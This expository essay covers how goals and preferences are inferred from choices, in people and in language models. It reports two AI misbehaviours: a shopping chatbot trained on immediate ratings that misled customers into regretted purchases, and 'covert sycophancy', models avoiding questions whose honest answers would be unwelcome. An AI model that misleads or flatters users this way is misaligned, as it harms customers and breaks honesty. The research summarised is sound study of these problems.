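Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in every row, but it doesn't help when a person judges by regret and has false beliefs. The delivery experiment favoured regret over partial return, and Marklund and Van Roy tested their method only on simulated people. It therefore matters a good deal whether regret or bootstrapped return fits real people better.

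With the theorem, the chaining inference no longer needs one of the four assumptions listed earlier, that the agent's beliefs are correct. It still requires that she have an overall preference, which is the first axiom, and that her judgments of clips follow from it, which is the second. If the woman with the Italian course has no settled preference between whole years, or judges a clip of one evening without regard to such a preference, the theorem does not justify inferring one from her answers.

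### When the model of limits is wrong

Nobody has a perfect model of human limits, so it matters how much error a method can tolerate. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have studied this for inverse reinforcement learning. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a method that assumes the agent chooses perfectly tolerates no error in that assumption, while one that assumes Boltzmann rationality tolerates many kinds of error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the exact conditions for both.

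The Boltzmann model tolerates occasional slips because it gives the highest value to whichever action the agent takes most often. It therefore identifies the best policy correctly as long as the agent's most frequent action in each state is the best one, however noisy the rest of its behaviour is. But it wrongly ranks television highest for the woman who watches it on most evenings because she never thinks past bedtime.

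Errors about the discount factor or about the effects of actions are more serious. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that a very wide range of models tolerate no error at all in either. The reason, for the discount factor, is that some changes to a reward function have no effect on behaviour. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), and add to the reward for each step from s to s′ the amount

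γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Whatever the agent gains in this way by entering a state, it loses by leaving, so its choices stay the same. An observer can't tell which version of the rewards the agent has, which doesn't matter if the observer assumes the right γ. But suppose the agent's γ is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.91. Each step then leaves 0.01 × Φ(s′) that does not cancel. Φ can be as large as we like, so these remainders can outweigh the real rewards.

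This worst case requires an agent with a rather strange reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards. But they show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the rewards is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person. A more accurate model of human psychology would then lead to better inferences. They found support for this in control tasks with simulated and human data.

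An observer may also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she was effectively unable to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the option she chose is the worst one for her true goal among those the robot assumes she had, so the robot becomes confident that she has the opposite goal. Some errors about the options do much less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure may be able to choose assumptions that risk only the less harmful errors.

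The chaining inference can be seen as an error of this kind, because it treats the woman's choices between an episode and a set of exercises as choices between whole years.

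## Testing whether the agent wants the whole chain

The woman's record contains no choice between whole years, and even a good model of her limits can't supply one. An observer can look for new evidence by watching what an agent does when the same situation comes up again, or by changing something and seeing how the agent responds. The LessWrong commenter who doubted the chaining inference suggested watching whether the chain becomes more common with practice, showing the agent where its steps lead, and pointing out any loop it is repeating. Psychologists test for goals by changing an action's outcome, and economists do so by offering people a way to bind themselves to a plan.

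Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to an agent's reactions to these tests, so the observer still has to assume something about how the agent plans, but doesn't have to assume that it plans well. It may be enough to assume that the agent learns from experience, or that it chooses better when it knows more.

### Whether the chain becomes more common

The commenter imagined a small child with a rumbling stomach looking at a cupcake and a cricket. The child eats the cricket and cries. An observer who assumes nothing about the child's competence can't conclude anything from this. But suppose that by the fiftieth repetition the child reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. If the observer assumes that the child learns, the change is evidence that it prefers the cupcake, or something that follows from eating it. The crying and smiling also become informative, because the observer has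 seen which choice each accompanies. For a chain, the commenter wanted to see the agent complete the whole sequence and then start it more often when it had the chance.

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, turn a similar idea into a method for estimating what advertisers want. Advertisers bid for places beside search results and pay when someone clicks. An observer can see the bids but not v, the amount a click is worth to the advertiser. Economists used to assume that every bid was the best reply to the other bids. Nekipelov and his co-authors assume only that the advertiser learns well enough to have little regret, which here means that no single bid, repeated throughout, would have done much better. For every fixed bid b′,

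average profit from the actual bids ≥ average profit from always bidding b′ − ε

where ε is the regret that the observer allows. The method finds all the pairs of v and ε that satisfy this condition.

Suppose an advertiser can choose among three bids:

| Bid per click | Clicks a day | Cost a day | Profit a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10 | $5 | 10v − 5 |
| $2 | 20 | $25 | 20v − 25 |
| $3 | 25 | $50 | 25v − 50 |

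If she always bids $2, she has no regret as long as a click is worth between $2 and $5 to her. If the observer allows a regret of $5 a day, the range widens to between $1.50 and $6. She might instead spend ten of her first hundred days trying the other bids, five days at $1 and five at $3. If a click is worth $4, each day at $1 loses her $20 compared with bidding $2, and each day at $3 loses her $5. This averages $1.25 a day over the hundred days, so her early experiments hardly affect the estimate.

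In data from Microsoft's search auctions, Nekipelov and colleagues estimated that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% less than a click was worth to them. Advertisers had almost no regret on some of the listings in each account but much more on a large share of them, which suggests that they were still learning. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) used the value with the least regret as its estimate, and found exactly one such value for 119 of 120 bidders. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) extends the approach to agents who choose among many actions with unrelated payoffs, as people do outside auctions.

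The method has a serious weakness when an agent's choices affect its later options, because it compares each action with the alternatives as if everything else would have stayed the same. In the two-key experiment, a subject who always pressed key 1 waited two seconds less each time than she would have for key 2 at that moment. By this measure she had no regret, although she earned $2 when she could have earned $3. An observer who relied on the method would conclude that she had learned to get what she wanted.

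Learning is good evidence about a chain only if the agent has experienced several whole chains and can compare them. A child can choose between a cupcake and a cricket fifty times in a few months, but the woman with the Italian course needs a year to experience each chain.

A chain can also become more common because repetition builds a habit. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) paid a randomly chosen group of smartphone users to spend less time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The payments lasted three weeks and reduced use by 56 minutes a day. The group still used these apps 19 minutes a day less than people not offered payment in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. So using the apps less had weakened the habit, and using them more would presumably strengthen it.

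Participants predicted this lasting effect correctly but hardly acted on it. They knew about the payments three weeks in advance and could have made them easier to earn by cutting down early. They cut down early only about 12% as much as the researchers' model predicts for people who take their habits fully into account. So a person may know that tonight's use will make tomorrow's more likely and still choose as if it wouldn't.

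If an agent does something increasingly often, that is good evidence for predicting its future behavior. It is evidence of the agent's aim only if the observer can rule out habit. It is poor evidence that the agent endorses the behavior, since people who wish they didn't smoke may also smoke more regularly over time.

### Showing the agent where its steps lead

The commenter also suggested putting up signposts, such as pictures of the 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th actions in the chain and their results. If the agent then carried out the chain more readily, the observer would have some reason to think it preferred the whole chain. The experiments closest to this show people how their choices fit together and let them choose again. When Rabin and Weizsäcker displayed the combined results of two bets, for instance, almost everyone avoided the worse total.

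Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly students, about six rules of rational choice. For each rule, people could have it determine a later choice between lotteries or make that choice themselves. About 85% chose the rule. To check that people weren't just agreeing with whatever they saw, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you will choose C over A". Only about 10% accepted these.

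People then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked to produce violations. They broke rules they had accepted 30% of the time and rules they hadn't accepted 24% of the time, not a significant difference. Finally, the researchers showed people each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices. People could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or do nothing, and any of these decisions could determine their payment.

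| Rule | What it requires | Violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If A over B and B over C, then A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If A from A, B and C, then A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Consistency | If A over B once, then always | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Dominance | Take the lottery with better chances of every higher prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
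| Independence | Mixing both options with the same third lottery changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | Replacing that shared third lottery changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| All six rules | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The six opposite rules | | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(In the remaining cases people did both, or changed their choices but still broke the rule.)

The result for transitivity matters most here because the chaining inference depends on transitivity. When people learned that their choices were circular, they usually treated this as a mistake.

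Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data rule by rule. They found only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, for which people were clearly more willing to correct their choices than for the opposite rule. A new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, though the effect was smaller. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated rules even after an explanation. However, the original data contain only seven violations of the opposite of the consistency rule, so the lack of a clear difference for that rule doesn't show much.

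Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used a similar procedure with 596 students who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Two to four weeks later, 237 of them repeated it. In this group, circular choices fell from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%, and conflicts between differently presented versions of the same choice fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. The students became more consistent, but the researchers found no sign that they became systematically more or less cautious.

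Benjamin and colleagues argue that revised choices are closer to what a person would want after full deliberation and without errors, which makes the procedure a test of endorsement. Its main weakness is that people may change their answers because they think they ought to. As a check, the researchers also asked students to reconsider pairs of choices that already agreed. The students changed only 1.9% of these, compared with 46.0% of the conflicting pairs, so they were not changing answers just because someone asked. But a student who thought the researchers wanted consistency would also have left the matching pairs alone. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) also criticizes existing methods of this kind for involving some "education" or "preaching".

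An experiment with shopping chatbots comes closer to showing people the consequences of their steps. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one chatbot on ratings given straight after a conversation and another on ratings given after a simulation of what happened next. A language model played the customer and gave the ratings in both cases. Then 200 people each used one of the two chatbots to shop for a product with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

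| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' decisions to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Both chatbots received almost the same ratings before the outcome, so an observer with only those ratings would have had no warning that one chatbot was misleading people.

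The chain in this experiment was short, with a conversation, a purchase and one fact about the product. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer processes with several stages may need more elaborate simulations. Someone showing the woman her year of television would have to decide which evenings to include, and she might answer differently after seeing a calendar with 250 crossed-out squares than after seeing the best scenes. When the second chatbot was trained, the simulated outcome did not depend on what the chatbot had told the customer, so it could not improve its score by raising false hopes. An observer who shows an agent where its choices lead needs a similar safeguard against choosing pictures that favour one answer.

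The agent also needs a reason to trust the signposts. The commenter thought that an observer would first have to establish, over many occasions, that the observer's signals forecast what would happen. Even then, the agent might be right to hesitate if other people were giving it false forecasts. Some subjects in the money-machine experiments did not fully believe the hints they got. If the woman keeps watching after seeing a forecast of her year, she may accept that year or may think the forecast is wrong.

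Signposts show the agent the whole chain, so they can provide evidence about whether it endorses that chain. They are weaker evidence about what the agent was aiming at before. If the woman had never thought about the year as a whole, her approval of it now can't explain why she watched television in March.

### Loops that gain or lose something

The commenter thought an observer could learn most from behaviour that goes in a loop and has a side effect each time round. The observer would point out both to the agent. If each round earns money, the agent may reply "that's the point" and do more of it, but if each round loses money, the agent may see a "tragedy" and do less. The trader who keeps paying to exchange a ring, a watch and a pen would stop on learning where the dollars were going, unless the trader liked going in circles.

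Payday loans are a real example. These small, expensive loans fall due on the borrower's next payday, and many borrowers pay a fee to postpone repayment. Suppose someone borrows $300 and pays $45 every two weeks to put off repaying it. After seven postponements she has paid $315 and still owes $300.

Bertrand and Morse (2009), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tested what happens when borrowers see how such costs add up, in an experiment with a national chain of payday lenders. J-PAL's *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States*, a summary by a research centre on poverty, reports the effects on borrowing per pay cycle:

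| Information | Reduction in borrowing |
|---|---|
| How the fees add up in dollars | $55 (23%) |
| How the annual interest rate compares with other rates | $38 (16%) |
| How long borrowers typically take to repay | $28 (12%) |

Bertrand and Morse report that the dollar information also made people 11% less likely to take out new loans over the next four months. Borrowers could already have calculated their own totals by multiplying, so the change suggests that some had been considering only one fee at a time and were not borrowing for the sake of the growing total.

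Most of the borrowing continued, but this doesn't show that the remaining borrowers wanted the loop. *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a post on the credit and bankruptcy blog Credit Slips, notes that the information affected only people whose loans were small relative to their income. People with larger loans may have been unable to get out of the loop. An observer who took their lack of response as approval would be repeating the chaining inference.

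Experienced borrowers may foresee the chain of repeat loans and still want to escape it. Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, asked payday borrowers how likely they were to borrow again. The least experienced quarter underestimated the likelihood, but the other three quarters were right on average. Borrowers were also willing to pay a significant premium for an incentive to avoid future borrowing. The sample was 1,205 borrowers at 41 lending centres in Indiana, according to J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions*.

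The same study also suggests that an observer should judge the first loan separately from the seven postponements, because a person can have a good reason for the loan without wanting the postponements. In the researchers' model, banning payday loans would make borrowers worse off than existing rules do, while limits on repeated borrowing might make them better off.

An agent that does more of something after learning about a side effect may not have been pursuing that side effect before. Suppose a bank rounds up a customer's card payments and saves the difference. At the end of the year it tells her that she has saved $400, and she starts using the card more often. This is good evidence that she likes saving the money. But if she hadn't noticed the savings before, they can't have been her reason for using the card, and saving became one of her aims only after she read the message.

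A message can also bias people's choices. The payday lenders' customers learned how their fees added up, but they may also have needed reminding that a loan had paid the rent. The fairest test would describe both the drawbacks and the benefits of the loop, and come from someone with no stake in the answer.

### Changing the outcome

Psychologists use a procedure called outcome devaluation to test whether an animal acts to get a result or from habit. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and see how often it still presses. They give no food during this test, so the rat can't learn from it that pressing now brings something it doesn't want. If the rat presses less than before, it was apparently pressing to get the food, and if it presses just as often, it was probably acting from habit. To test a person, researchers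 might let her eat her fill of a snack and then see whether she still presses the button that used to deliver it.

A goal-directed agent computes Q(s, a), the value of action a in state s, from the outcome it expects, so its choice changes as soon as it stops wanting that outcome. A habitual agent uses a stored value and needs new experience to revise it.

To test for an overall goal, an observer has to change the end of the chain without changing the individual steps. Suppose the observer suspects that the woman is avoiding Italian because her employer will send her to Rome if she learns it. The employer then cancels all transfers. If she was trying to avoid Rome, she no longer has that reason to skip the exercises. If the episodes drew her, she will probably spend her evenings the same way. If the series got worse instead and she stopped watching, that would show that she had wanted good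 episodes, which the observer already had reason to believe.

An observer can also change what an action leads to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects, and uses this definition in an algorithm for finding agents in data about causes and effects. Suppose the woman's streaming service starts putting a short Italian lesson into every episode, so that watching television now leads to learning the language. If she watched in order to avoid Italian, she would look for another way to spend the evening, but if she liked the series, she would probably put up with the lessons.

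*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adopts the main idea of Kenton and colleagues but criticises their method. Their algorithm can find an agent in one description of a situation and none in another, even when both descriptions amount to the same causal model. It also needs the user to say in advance which variables represent what an agent wants. The newer approach avoids the first problem and replaces the yes-or-no answer with a continuous score, which measures how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. A continuous score suits people better, since someone may pursue a year-long plan on some evenings and forget about it on others.

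Changing the outcome is the most direct test of what an agent is aiming at, but a negative result can mislead. The woman may not have heard that the transfers have been cancelled, or may have heard and not thought about what it means for her evenings. An agent with limited attention can have a goal and still fail to respond when the route to it changes. A positive result is not evidence that the agent endorses the goal, since the gambler who wishes he didn't gamble will still find another casino if his usual one closes.

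### Paying to be held to a plan

People sometimes restrict their own later choices. Someone who locks away her television on weekdays seems to expect that she will want to watch it, and to prefer now that she not watch. Economists call this a commitment device. It can be evidence of what she endorses because she is deciding about a whole series of evenings at once.

In the smartphone experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave some of their roughly 2,000 American participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override it immediately. They were neither required nor paid to set limits, but 78% of those with the tool set limits that restricted their use, and kept using them into the final weeks. Their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, people gave up $4.20 to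 keep the tool for three weeks.

An observer who applied the chaining inference to the other participants' records would conclude that they wanted all the hours they spent on their phones. The limits suggest that many of them would have chosen fewer. The researchers estimate that without self-control problems people would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on the six apps, a reduction of 31%. This estimate is larger than the reduction the tool produced because it includes the long-run effect of weaker habits. It also depends on the model's assumptions, such as how habits fade.

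Individuals differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. It also stresses that people who use something more than they would like may still benefit a lot from it. It puts the cost of the excess use at about $20 billion a year for all American users, while estimates of the annual benefit from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. A person may therefore endorse most of a chain but wish it were shorter, and an observer who asks only whether she wants it will miss this.

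People also accept commitments for other reasons. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered gym members contracts that penalised them for going too rarely, and separate contracts that penalised them for going too often. Neither kind offered any financial gain. About half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer. It is hard to see what plan both contracts could serve. People may have been confused, or may have accepted because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The researchers also gave some people information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency over time. This information reduced demand for the contracts, when it should have increased demand if people wanted the contracts to overcome that inconsistency.

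Allcott, Gentzkow and Song reply that their participants set limits repeatedly and kept them for twelve weeks, whereas the gym members accepted an unfamiliar contract once. People who used the limits more also reported more trouble controlling their use, a link mostly missing among the gym members. Their evidence is therefore more convincing, but the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and the researchers expect the tool would have had a smaller effect without this help.

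Refusing a commitment is weak evidence that someone is content with the chain. The woman with the Italian course might refuse to lock away her television because she may catch flu in February and want to watch it. She might also refuse because she is sure she will start the exercises tomorrow without help, as she has been sure on each of the 250 evenings.

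## Language models: from pairwise choices to goals

Researchers now infer the goals of language models from small choices too. A model is in some ways easier to study than a person, because researchers can give it the same choice a thousand times, in any order and wording, and it won't remember its earlier answers. They can also read its reasoning and record the activity inside its network.

In the best-known experiments on language models, the model chooses between whole outcomes, such as a fall in world poverty, but takes no steps towards any of them. The record of the woman with the Italian course, by contrast, contained many steps but no choice between whole years. An observer of the model therefore has to find out whether its ranking of outcomes guides anything it does.

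### Fitting a utility function to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. One outcome might be that global poverty falls by 10%, and another that the model receives a horse. The researchers then looked for a single utility function that would account for all the answers.

Since a model may answer the same question differently each time, the function has to predict probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model does this by giving each option i a score θ_i:

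P(i over j) = e^θ_i / (e^θ_i + e^θ_j)

This is the Boltzmann formula from earlier, applied to two options. Suppose a model chooses the fall in poverty over the horse 88% of the time, and the horse over a kayak 73% of the time. Scores of 3 for the fall in poverty, 1 for the horse and 0 for the kayak fit these figures, and they predict that the model will choose the fall in poverty over the kayak 95% of the time. If the model makes that choice only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three comparisons well.

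Mazeika and colleagues used an older model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of each option as a quantity that varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ, with a spread σ:

P(i over j) = Φ( (μ_i − μ_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A large spread means the model's choices involving that option are inconsistent. The researchers fitted the means and spreads in rounds, starting with a random set of pairs and then asking about pairs whose utilities looked close or whose outcomes had come up least often.

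The measure of success is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the option the model chose more often has the higher fitted utility. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied the method to 144 scenarios about education, with ten answers for each of the 10,296 possible pairs. It quotes the main conclusion of Mazeika and colleagues, that accuracy rises steadily with model size, so that a utility function better explains the preferences of larger models.

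High accuracy means that one ranking summarises the model's answers, but the model may not use such a ranking to produce them. Epicycles, similarly, predicted the positions of the planets well, although the planets don't move that way. The model also gives up nothing by answering, because the outcomes it chooses between are hypothetical.

### Making models do what they choose

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tried to give the choices consequences by requiring a model to name its choice on the first line and then carry it out. (This is a different group from the one that set the myopic traps.) They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

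| Experiment | Options | What the model did next |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A list of items to process, or one twice as long | Processed the list it chose |
| Questions | 900 pairs from 200 questions in ten categories | Answered the question it chose |
| Work tasks | 720 pairs from 180 professional tasks in nine sectors | Began the task it chose |

In the last experiment, the researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to save money, but the models weren't told about this limit before they chose.

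Most models preferred the shorter list more strongly when the task was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. The researchers also estimated how particular features of a question affected the models' choices, using Elo points, the scale that ranks chess players. The last column converts these into the chance of choosing a question with the feature over one at the reference level that is otherwise alike:

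| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A good answer would be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| The question is obscene | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues call the third of these effects covert sycophancy, because a model that avoids such questions never has to disappoint anyone. That reading is plausible, but the choices alone don't establish it. A model might avoid the same questions because they are harder to answer well or resemble questions it was trained to treat with care. The researchers acknowledge that features they didn't label could be causing the preferences they found.

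They measured consistency by counting cycles among sets of three options. The three pairwise choices in each set can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of the sets. On the questions, cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67 across the 20 models.

Some of this trend arises because several models tended to choose whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two work tasks by 257 to 1. Because the researchers assigned the positions at random, a model that always took the first option would produce as many cycles as one that chose by coin flip. When they excluded six models with strong position biases, the correlation on the questions weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation (−0.43) was no longer statistically significant. On the work tasks,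 the correlation among the 13 remaining models was −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. This is reasonable if the question is whether someone could exploit the model, but less helpful to an observer looking for goals. A weak model that stops favoring the first option becomes more consistent without necessarily gaining clearer goals.

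The researchers define a preference as a stable disposition to choose certain kinds of task, so their results are mainly about prediction. One part of the study suggests that such predictions have limits. When the researchers let the models write about anything they liked, 84% of 400 essays were contemplative, often about memory or attention. The models also nearly always preferred questions that invited this kind of writing. But when the researchers gave the models free time with a computer terminal and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. An observer who had inferred from the choices between questions that these models wanted to spend their time in quiet reflection would have wrongly predicted what they did when they had other options.

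### One ordering or several

A model's inconsistent answers might be random variation around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this with a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Write p_ij for the probability of choosing i over j. Then

if p_ij ≥ 1/2 and p_jk ≥ 1/2, then p_ik ≥ the larger of p_ij and p_jk

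Suppose a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If it has one ranking and the same kind of noise affects every option, A must be further above C than above B, so the model should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 65% of the time, it falls short of that minimum by 15 percentage points.

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models (models whose internal parameters anyone can download) with between 7 and 35 billion parameters. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks:

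- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should hit
- which of two US cities has more people
- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life

The researchers asked about every pair many times, with four wordings and both orders of presentation. For each model, they found the single ranking with uniform noise that came closest to its choices, simulated 1,000 sets of answers from that ranking, and compared the simulated shortfalls with the model's. They rejected the single ranking in nearly all cases. The excess shortfalls remained when they looked at one wording and one order at a time, so a preference for the first option can't explain them.

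The excess varied widely. Its median across wordings and orders was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, but 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With so many answers, even a tiny departure from a single ranking is statistically significant.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several rankings, each consistent, and draw on a different one from answer to answer. The idea comes from the theory of voting. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

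| Ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | Yes | Yes | No |
| B, then C, then A | No | Yes | Yes |
| C, then A, then B | Yes | No | Yes |

A language model can choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. Its overall choices then form a cycle, even though it answers each question from some consistent ranking.

To look for such mixtures, the researchers fitted models with up to five rankings, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores, weight and probability of a random answer. The mixture predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives. DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices on the car dilemmas required the equivalent of nearly five rankings, while Gemma 4 31B's required only one, which favoured protecting children and pregnant women. Human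 answers to the same dilemmas required between two and three. The human ranking with the most weight (59%) resembled Gemma's, and another, with 26%, favoured people of high status.

Separate rankings can come from conflicting values or from a persistent mistake. Some models needed several rankings even for city populations, where there is nothing to value. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. An observer can tell which explanation is more likely only by knowing what the question was about.

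The mixture also leaves some inconsistency unexplained. In eight of the 28 model-task combinations, including Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, the best fit used a single ranking, even though the tests that held wording and order fixed had shown more shortfalls than a single ranking with uniform noise allows.

One possible explanation is that the noise varies between options. In Thurstone's model, as Mazeika and colleagues used it, each option has its own spread. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and spreads of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. A language model that fits this description would choose A over B 92% of the time and B over C 63% of the time, but A over C only 74% of the time. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity even though they come from a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues compared their mixture with Bradley–Terry models, which don't allow a different spread for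 each option, so their test doesn't rule out the Thurstone model.

Unequal spreads cannot produce a full cycle, however, because the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues found full cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

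### Whether the findings conflict

The two studies' findings are mostly compatible. Wang and colleagues found that models become more consistent, but this is a trend across models of very different capability, and the number of cycles can fall while staying well above zero. Chawla and colleagues found that no single ranking describes the models, but they studied seven fairly small ones and applied a stricter condition. A model that chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, and A over C 85% of the time, breaks strong stochastic transitivity but produces a cycle only about 13% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices.

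We also can't use the studies to check each other on whether a model has a mixture of rankings or a single noisy one. Telling these apart requires many answers to the same question, which the count of cycles doesn't use. Chawla and colleagues did not test the most capable models, so these may have settled on one ranking. The results for the two Gemma models they tested are mixed. On the car dilemmas, it took fewer rankings to describe the choices of the newer, larger model than those of the older one, but on the jokes it took about three for the newer model and one for the older.

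If a model kept one ranking throughout a long task, it could pursue a consistent goal, even if its ranking varied unpredictably between conversations. If it drew a new ranking at each step, it could undo its own work, like the trader who pays to go in circles. Neither study tested whether models keep the same ranking throughout a task.

Even full consistency in a model's choices would not determine what its goal is. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the axioms of revealed preference to evaluate and train models, because these axioms require no human judgment about which answers are right. Andrews stresses that a model can pass these tests and still pursue a terrible objective.

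He also describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between goods. It scored above 0.997 on an index where 1 is perfect consistency, higher than people in similar experiments. But each budget covered only two goods, and in that case any chooser who is consistent in pairs is also consistent over longer cycles.

Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role in each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that its answers should agree across roles. An observer inferring a goal from the model's choices also has to decide whether to expect that agreement. A model that is thrifty as an accountant and lavish as a party planner may be following instructions well in both roles.

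### What models say and what they choose

An observer can ask people what they want and compare their answers with what they do. This comparison is less straightforward for language models, because the result depends on which answers the researchers allow.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They asked each model which of two values mattered more, then gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which those values conflicted. They ranked the values by each method and calculated how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

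| Where the model could answer "equal" or "it depends" | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely between models, at about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Only when comparing values in the abstract | Higher for most models, at about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In both parts | Near zero or negative for many models |

When the models could decline to choose between abstract values, each declined at least 48% of the time, and some always declined. The resulting rankings included only the values on which a model took a side, and they predicted its choices in the dilemmas better. When the models could also decline in the dilemmas, few decisive choices remained to rank.

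This casts some doubt on experiments that force a choice, including those of Wang and colleagues and Chawla and colleagues. Forced choices produce a ranking even if there was no preference beforehand, and that ranking may look quite orderly. Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral answers from their rankings, so the low agreement in the last row partly reflects a shortage of data. They also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas, but this didn't reliably make its choices match the ranking and often made the agreement worse.

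Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, looked at medical decisions, where an observer also has to know what the model believes. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. Separately, they had the models diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The model's expected cost for each decision is then

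- diagnosing the condition: (1 − p) × c_FP
- ruling it out: p × c_FN
- deferring: c_defer

where p is the probability the model gave, c_FP is the cost of a false alarm and c_FN is the cost of missing the condition. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed case 4 and a deferral 0.5. A model that minimises its expected cost will rule the condition out below 12.5%, defer between 12.5% and 50%, and diagnose it above 50%. Working backwards from many decisions, and allowing for random noise, the researchers estimated the ratios between the costs that would best explain each model's behaviour.

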